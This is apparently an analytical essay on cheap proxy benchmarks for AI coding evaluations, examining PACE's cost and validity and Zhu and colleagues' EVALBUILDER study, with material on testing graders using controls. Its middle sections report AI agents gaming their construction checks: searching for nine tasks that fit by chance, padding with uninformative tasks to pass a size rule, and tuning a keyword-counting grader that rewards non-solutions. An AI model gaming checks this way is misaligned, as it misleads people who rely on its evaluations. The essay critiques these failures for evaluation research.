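The main baseline for PACE is a random subset of the reference's own items. Song and colleagues find that, averaged over the four references, this subset has to cost roughly 100 times as much as PACE to match its quality. The ratio is plausible because PACE's items cost about a cent each. Its 100 items for SWE-bench Verified cost about $1 per model in total, and a random subset with that budget could not include even one reference item.

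A random subset of the full evaluation is a fairly demanding baseline, partly because its marks usually come from the same runs as the full scores. The same chance variation then affects both, an advantage PACE's questions lack. The random subset also keeps improving as it grows and eventually reaches the full score, whereas PACE levels off. PACE's average error was 4.02 points with 25 items, 3.80 with 100, 3.30 with 400 and 3.44 with 500, so someone who needs an error of 1 point can't get it from PACE, however many items they use.

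Song and colleagues do not report the third baseline, a single general benchmark, although they had the models' results on all 19. Adding it would take little work and would show whether selecting individual items is necessary.

### Visual puzzles in a proxy for text-only coding

SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 63 of the 100 items PACE chose for it come from two visual benchmarks, one of puzzles and one of questions about web pages. Song and colleagues reasonably explain that these items predict well because they separate the leading models most sharply, while most models in the panel can already handle the simpler coding questions.

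Chance is another possible explanation. With 13 source models, an item unrelated to the reference has roughly a 0.3% probability of correlating with it beyond 0.75 in either direction. If all 44,000 candidates were unrelated, about 130 would still pass that threshold, more than enough to fill the proxy. The held-out results make it unlikely that PACE's items are mostly unrelated to the reference, but SWE-bench Verified has the weakest held-out results of the four.

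The items may also reflect a feature of this panel. Some of its models, such as Qwen3 Coder, work only with text, so visual items may partly distinguish developers that invest in image input from those that don't. If developers that invest in image input also tend to build better coding agents, the items will predict coding scores even though they don't measure coding.

This matters most for monitoring checkpoints during training, one of the uses Song and colleagues suggest. Training a model on more software repairs may improve its reference score without changing its answers to visual puzzles, in which case the proxy would miss the gain. Better training on images could raise the predicted score without improving coding. A correlation across different companies' models is little evidence about either case, so a developer should first test the proxy on several versions of one model.

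### The full cost of a proxy

The price per evaluation excludes most of what a builder pays. At Song and colleagues' estimated prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the costs for each model are approximately as follows.

| Cost | Per model | For 14 source models |
|---|---|---|
| Running the four references | $1,272 | $17,800 |
| Running all 19 candidate benchmarks | $892 | $12,500 |
| Running the four finished proxies | $5 | |

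The candidate benchmarks are cheap per item but contain nearly 60,000 items. One benchmark of long documents accounts for $326 of the $892. PACE used about 44,000 of the items, so the actual cost may have been lower. Selecting the items takes minutes on a laptop, but the staff time for setup may not be negligible.

If $c_{\text{ref}}$ and $c_{\text{pool}}$ are the first two costs per model, $L$ is the cost of staff time, and $c_{\text{alt}}$ is the price of the evaluation that the proxy replaces, the number of future evaluations needed to recover the investment is

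$$E = \frac{K\,(c_{\text{ref}} + c_{\text{pool}}) + L}{c_{\text{alt}} - c_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

A builder who pays for everything spends about $30,300, excluding staff time. Using the proxy saves $1,267 per future model compared with running all four references, so the builder recovers the cost after 24 models. Staff time of $10,000 would add eight more models.

But if a random subset of the reference would be just as accurate as the proxy, the proxy's saving should be measured against the cost of that subset rather than the full reference. If the subset costs 100 times as much as the proxy, or about $500 per model, the saving falls to about $495.

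| What the builder has to pay for | Models to break even against the full references | Models to break even against equally accurate random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| References and candidate benchmarks | 24 | 61 |
| Candidate benchmarks only | 10 | 25 |

The second row applies when someone else has already published the reference results, as OpenHands had here. The figures are rough because prices vary widely between models. For example, OpenHands puts DeepSeek V3.2 at about a tenth of the price of Claude, and a panel of inexpensive source models would cost far less. However, leaving out the strongest models to save money creates the conditions in which fitted formulas fail.

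A proxy must also recover the cost of building it before it goes out of date. Nine of the top 15 models in a June 2026 snapshot of the OpenHands leaderboard on Hugging Face were not in PACE's panel. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, have higher average scores than Opus 4.6, the strongest source model. Adding four new models to the panel would cost about $8,700. To recover that, the builder would need to evaluate seven further models if the alternative is running the full references, or 18 if the alternative is running random subsets. A laboratory that tests hundreds of checkpoints a month will recover it easily, provided the proxy works on checkpoints, but a buyer who compares five products a year will not and is better off running a random subset.

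### Screening with the proxy, confirming with the reference

A developer can combine the two, using the proxy to shorten a long list of candidates and a random sample of reference items to choose among those that remain. Song and colleagues recommend PACE for this kind of screening before a full agent evaluation.

Suppose a developer has 20 candidates whose scores on SWE-bench Verified have a standard deviation of 3 points. The proxy costs $1 per candidate, and a reference item costs $1.19. The table shows how many points above the average candidate the chosen one would score on the full benchmark, for three correlations between the proxy and the reference. It assumes normally distributed scores and a disagreement rate of 0.2 between candidates.

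| Design | Cost | Correlation 0.61 | Correlation 0.30 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 reference items for all 20 | $11,900 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 40 reference items for all 20 | $952 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Proxy only | $20 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Proxy for all 20, then 200 reference items for the best four | $972 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

At a correlation of 0.61, PACE's result on SWE-bench Verified, the mixed design achieves about 80% of the possible gain for 8% of the cost, and clearly beats spending the same money on a small reference sample for every candidate. It is still ahead if the correlation among these candidates is only 0.30. If the proxy is worthless, the developer loses 0.3 points compared with spreading the reference items evenly, whereas relying on the proxy alone would lose the whole gain. Almost all of the $972 goes on confirmation, so shrinking the proxy stage would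 save little.

Screening with a weak proxy can still do harm, as Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*. They consider AI agents that search through many machine-learning solutions and judge them by shortened training runs. With weak proxies, the agents promote candidates that look good early and fail later, but strong proxies take too much compute to run on every candidate. They also object to letting each candidate define its own evaluation, because the results would not be comparable, and propose an external layer that evaluates all candidates.

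Confirmation catches candidates that the proxy overrated, but not good ones that it rejected. To estimate how often the proxy rejects good candidates, the developer can run the same 200 reference items on two of the 16 rejected candidates, chosen at random, for $476. Two are too few for a reliable estimate from one search, but the results accumulate over repeated searches. If the developer needs the winner's full reference score, the remaining 300 items cost another $357. The proxy's prediction is a poor substitute for that score because the developer chose the winner partly for its high prediction.

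## What happens when all the checks are applied to one set of proxies?

Most studies of proxies test one or two properties. Zhu and colleagues tested ten proxies that AI agents built in their EVALBUILDER framework. They measured ranking, transfer to held-out models, error, bias and spread, all on fresh responses. They also published histories of how the agents arrived at each proxy.

### How the agents built the proxies

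The references were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Five AI agents (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) each built one proxy for each reference, with up to 16 hours per proxy. For each proxy, the agent received the reference scores of seven source models and records of their attempts at the reference tasks. It then wrote about 50 new prompts and a grader, a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1.

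The agents worked in rounds. After each round, a fixed program compared the source models' proxy scores with their reference scores and reported the ranking agreement, bias and spread. Each agent then looked for pairs of models in the wrong order, tasks on which every model got the same mark, and marks that seemed wrong, and revised the prompts or the grader. In a final round, it submitted either one saved version or a combination of tasks from several versions.

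A session could end early if three rounds in a row brought no improvement in

$$\rho - 0.25 \times \min(1, |\text{spread ratio} - 1|).$$

A proxy with a rho of 0.5 and a spread ratio of 0.2 would score 0.30. Stretching its scores to a spread ratio of 1 would raise this to 0.50 without improving the ranking.

A valid version needed at least 40 tasks, answers from every source model on at least 80% of them, and a grader that produced a usable rank correlation. No automatic check tested whether the grader suited each task.

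Zhu and colleagues held out three models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The agents did not see these models' reference results and were not supposed to be able to query the models. After each submission, the researchers collected fresh responses from all ten models and scored them with the submitted grader.

### Five measures, five winners

In the table, "held-out pairs" includes pairs of one source model and one held-out model. The published accuracies imply 45 usable pairs on Terminal-Bench and 42 on SWE-bench, where three pairs tie on the reference.

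| Reference | Builder | All pairs | Source pairs | Held-out pairs | Rho | Mean error | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.277 | 0.26 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.153 | 0.88 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.33 | -0.18 | 0.336 | 0.12 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 | -0.06 | 0.158 | 0.06 |
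| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.207 | 0.64 |
| SWE-bench | GLM-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.082 | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.14 | -0.19 | 0.187 | 3.91 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.030 | 0.43 |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.079 | 0.20 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.222 | 0.27 |

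On SWE-bench, a different builder's proxy ranks first on each of five measures. GPT-5.4's proxy has the highest accuracy over all pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's has the highest accuracy on source pairs, Claude Opus 4.7's has the highest rho, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's has the smallest error, and GLM-5.2's has the spread ratio closest to 1. Reporting only one measure could therefore make any of the five proxies look like the best, depending on which measure was chosen.

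DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest error of the proxies, 0.030, but was only about as accurate as a constant prediction. Zhu and colleagues do not list the reference scores. However, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models independently, has published SWE-bench Verified scores for what appear to be the same ten models, ranging from 70.0% to 82.8%. Predicting the average of the seven source models every time would give a mean error of 0.031 on those scores.

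DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proxy for the same reference exaggerated the differences between models, but six of the ten proxies shrank them by more than half. The ten models' scores have a standard deviation of 3.8 points on Vals AI's figures. GPT-5.4's 41-task proxy has a spread ratio of 0.20, which would reduce this to about 0.8 points, or about a third of what one task on that proxy is worth.

### A proxy that depended on nine tasks

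DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first SWE-bench proxy had 60 tasks and ordered 60% of the pairs of source models correctly. Every source model got full marks on many of the programming tasks, so the agent wrote a larger pool, searched it for tasks whose results matched the reference scores, and found nine. The framework rejected this version for having too few tasks, so the agent added 31 tasks on which all the source models had scored the same.

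The resulting 40-task version ordered 90% of the source pairs correctly, with a rho of about 0.97. All of this agreement came from the nine tasks. Even a pool of only 60 tasks offers about 15 billion ways to choose nine, while seven models can be ranked in 5,040 ways. With so many combinations, a search can easily find tasks that produce the right order by chance. The agent recognised that the core was narrow and tried broader combinations, but these lowered the agreement with the source models, so it kept the nine.

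The submitted version had 50 tasks and the same accuracy of 0.90 on stored responses. On fresh responses, accuracy fell to 0.55 on the same source pairs and was 0.32 on held-out pairs. Zhu and colleagues consider overfitting a plausible cause but note that they can't distinguish it from variation in the models' answers or in the grading with only one run. The cause matters less to a user, since the ranking was unreliable either way.

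This proxy's grader also stretched each mark, then set anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0, which can change the order of models. Suppose the stretch turns a mark $s$ into $2s - 0.5$. Model A has marks of 1.0 and 0.4, and model B has 0.65 twice, so A has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. After the stretch, A has 1.0 (reduced from 1.5) and 0.3, while B has 0.8 twice, so B has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.65.

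Other proxies also lost agreement. For the five proxies whose histories include both figures, the table compares accuracy on source pairs during construction with accuracy on fresh responses.

| Proxy | Correct pairs, stored responses | Correct pairs, fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
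| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 19 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 6 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

The four that looked good during construction got worse, and the one that looked bad got better. That is what happens when luck contributes to the stored result, because agents keep the versions that benefit from it. GLM-5.2, for instance, combined program tests, an AI judge and checks of the answer's structure into one mark. It tried seven sets of weights, which ordered between 12 and 15 of the 20 pairs correctly, and kept one that reached 15. (It changed its grader again in later rounds, so fresh responses are not the only difference in its row.)

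### A grader that counted keywords

GPT-5.4's proxy for SWE-bench failed in a different way. Its grader searched each answer for keywords and signs of code and tests, and adjusted the mark for the answer's length, but did not run the code.

Some of the agent's revisions corrected real mistakes, such as a rule for detecting refusals that had also matched a legitimate piece of web-page code. Other revisions mainly improved the fit to the source models. The agent changed the penalties for long and very long answers until the ranking improved, then shifted and stretched the scores to match the reference's average and spread. Later it added a small bonus for answers of moderate length with many keywords. By the end, the order, error and spread all looked good on the stored responses, but on fresh responses the scores bunched together and accuracy on source pairs was 0.55.

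Zhu and colleagues then tested the grader with a *negative control*, an answer known to be wrong that should get a low mark. For each task, they combined its keywords, a Python function that did nothing, some words about testing and irrelevant padding. These non-solutions got high marks. Yet this proxy had the highest overall pairwise accuracy of the five for SWE-bench, so the ranking measures did not reveal the fault.

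Its accuracy on held-out pairs is also doubtful, because up to nine of the 22 involve Kimi K2.6, which had answered in place of Kimi K2.5 while the agent was tuning the grader.

GPT-5.4's proxy for Terminal-Bench had a simpler fault. Many tasks had a sensible prompt and a reference answer, but the grader had only six branches and gave 0.1 to any non-empty answer on tasks they didn't cover. All ten models scored 0.1 on one such task, which asked for a function that merges overlapping intervals.

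The published results for this proxy are hard to reconcile with that grader. If each branch covers one task, no model could average more than about 0.23 on the proxy. Given the reported bias of +0.158, the models would then have to average 0.07 or less on the reference, but entries on Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard score between 58.7% and 83.8%. Zhu and colleagues also say the proxy has 50 tasks in one place and 43 in another, and they list all three of its saved rounds as invalid. The published results may describe a different version of the proxy.

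### Controls for graders

Giving a grader a few deliberately chosen answers can expose faults like these without testing more models. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, describes four kinds of test for a grader. In its example, an agent must report sales of 420 in one region and 380 in another.

| Test | Submitted report | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control | No report | Reject |
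| Positive control | A complete table of both regions | Accept |
| Near miss | A total of 800 without the regional detail | Reject |
| Valid alternative | A chart with the same information | Accept |

The first two tests are cheap and catch some serious errors. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, graded each of 580 tasks once with the reference solution and once with no solution. The reference solution passed every time. The empty one passed on one task, which the study removed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse case. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that returned nothing succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Many of the tasks were impossible by design, and for those the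 grader only checked that the agent had left the database unchanged.

Near misses, made by removing one step or altering one detail of a task's reference solution, are a harder test. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used them to test the official graders of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 89 tasks, the grader rejected every wrong solution and accepted the correct ones. On another 33, it rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near misses. On 23 tasks, it gave full marks for doing nothing.

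Builders can make near misses for programming tasks by breaking the reference solution, as *GameEngineBench* (2026) does to measure what its tests detect. Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions in DeepSWE, a benchmark with carefully handwritten tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still got full marks.

AI-written graders often err in the other direction, rejecting correct solutions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had GLM-5.2, one of the five builders above, write graders for the later Terminal-Bench 4.0. The best set rejected every empty attempt but accepted only 52% of the reference solutions, a flaw that negative controls alone would not have revealed.

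Controls have to match the grader's likely weaknesses. An empty answer contains no keywords, so it would not have exposed GPT-5.4's keyword counting. Grading one correct and one irrelevant answer on every task would have been enough to expose the Terminal-Bench grader, since both would have scored 0.1. Even a full set of controls can miss an error that the task and its grader share. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports scores of 1.000 for reference solutions and 0.000 for an agent that does nothing, but notes that these scores would not reveal a rule applied wrongly in both the generator and the scorer. It uses experts to check for such errors.

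The four tests require about 200 gradings for a proxy with 50 tasks. They also give a clear result on each task, whereas a ranking of ten models is very noisy.

### Were any of the proxies better than chance?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that frontier models have a promising but still limited ability to build benchmarks. They compare each proxy's accuracy with the 0.50 expected by chance, but not with the range that chance would produce, which is 0.26 to 0.74 for ten models. By that calculation, all ten proxies have accuracies within the chance range, the lowest being 0.40 and the highest 0.69.

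The rank correlations lead to the same result. The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives a threshold of 0.648 for ten models in a two-sided test at the 5% level, and no proxy reaches it. Claude Opus 4.7's 0.588 on SWE-bench passes the one-sided threshold of 0.564, but it is the highest of ten results. If ten proxies were all worthless and independent, at least one would pass that threshold about 40% of the time.

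Pooling the results adds little evidence. The ten proxies together ordered 232 of 435 pairs correctly, or 53%, and their average rho was 0.16. If their rankings were random and independent, an average of 0.16 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because all ten proxies rank the same few models and may share errors.

Faulty grading may also have contributed to that 0.588. Claude Opus 4.7's proxy ordered 10 of 20 source pairs correctly and gave all three held-out models the same score, but it got 15 of the 19 mixed pairs right. Its grader applied an AI judge's stored penalties only to source models, which may have helped the held-out models rank above them. Placing all three held-out models first would get 14 of 21 mixed pairs right on Vals AI's figures, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are among the strongest of the ten models.

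Zhu and colleagues also suggest that benchmark-building ability is closely related to coding and research ability. If so, the better builders should tend to do well on both references. But when the five builders are ranked by overall pairwise accuracy, their order on Terminal-Bench has a rho of exactly 0 with their order on SWE-bench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is second on one and last on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 is first on one and second on the other, which is consistent with greater skill, but each agent built only one proxy per reference, so we can't tell skill from luck.

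The test is more informative about how good the proxies could be. The most accurate proxy ordered 69% of pairs correctly, with an approximate 95% interval of 43% to 86%, which includes chance but excludes 90%. For comparison, Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and released the corrected set as version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings of 19 agents still had a rho of 0.958. The best proxy for version 2.1 had a rho of 0.47.

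Some of the disagreement on SWE-bench comes from the reference. If each of Vals AI's scores has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, as is typical on this benchmark, a second run would put only about 82% of the pairs among these ten models in the same order. The choice of scaffold can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with one scaffold and 76.4% with another, a large enough difference to move it from second place among the ten to about sixth.

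AI-written questions may still be able to reproduce a ranking. BenchMaker, the system in Yuan, Feng and colleagues' *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), wrote questions on which 12 models' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with their MMLU-Pro scores. That is far beyond chance for 12 models, though it may depend on how widely they differed in ability. BenchMaker also had an easier job than Zhu and colleagues' agents, because it replaced exam questions with other questions, while the agents had to replace long tasks involving files and tools with prompts that a model answers in text.

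### What a larger test would need

The first requirement is more held-out models, since three form only three pairs among themselves. Detecting a true pairwise accuracy of 0.70 with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 25 held-out models, and detecting 0.60 takes about 90.

Vals AI already lists SWE-bench Verified results for 88 entries, so researchers could test a proxy on dozens more models by collecting only their answers to the proxy's prompts. The held-out models should not all come from the top of that list, because the ten best entries all score between 92.0% and 97.0%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

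Terminal-Bench 2.1 has fewer public results. Its official leaderboard has 17 entries, which cost between $134 and $2,059 each, with a median of $287. Adding eight more to reach 25 would cost roughly $2,300 at the median price. However, Vals AI has replaced it with version 4.0 in its own index, according to the company's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, so a new study might do better to start with the later version.

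Comparing the agents that build the proxies requires repeated sessions. With 30 held-out models, distinguishing two agents whose proxies differ in true accuracy by 0.10 would take about seven sessions per agent. The real number is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that random errors are independent between sessions and that all of an agent's proxies are equally good. Even seven sessions of 16 hours each would take 112 hours per agent for one reference.

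The builders should also be separate from the models they rank. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were both builders and source models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was both a builder and a held-out model. An agent may write tasks that suit its own way of answering, or put its own mistakes into the answer key. For one SWE-bench proxy, GLM-5.2 used itself and MiniMax-M3, another source model, as judges.

The test also needs a baseline, such as 50 random issues from SWE-bench Verified. These would correctly order about 74% of the pairs among these ten models, assuming Vals AI's scores are the true ones and two models disagree on 20% of issues. Running them would cost an average of $40 per model at Vals AI's prices. The five SWE-bench proxies scored between 0.40 and 0.62. They are probably much cheaper to run, but Zhu and colleagues have so far estimated the time saved rather than measuring it directly.
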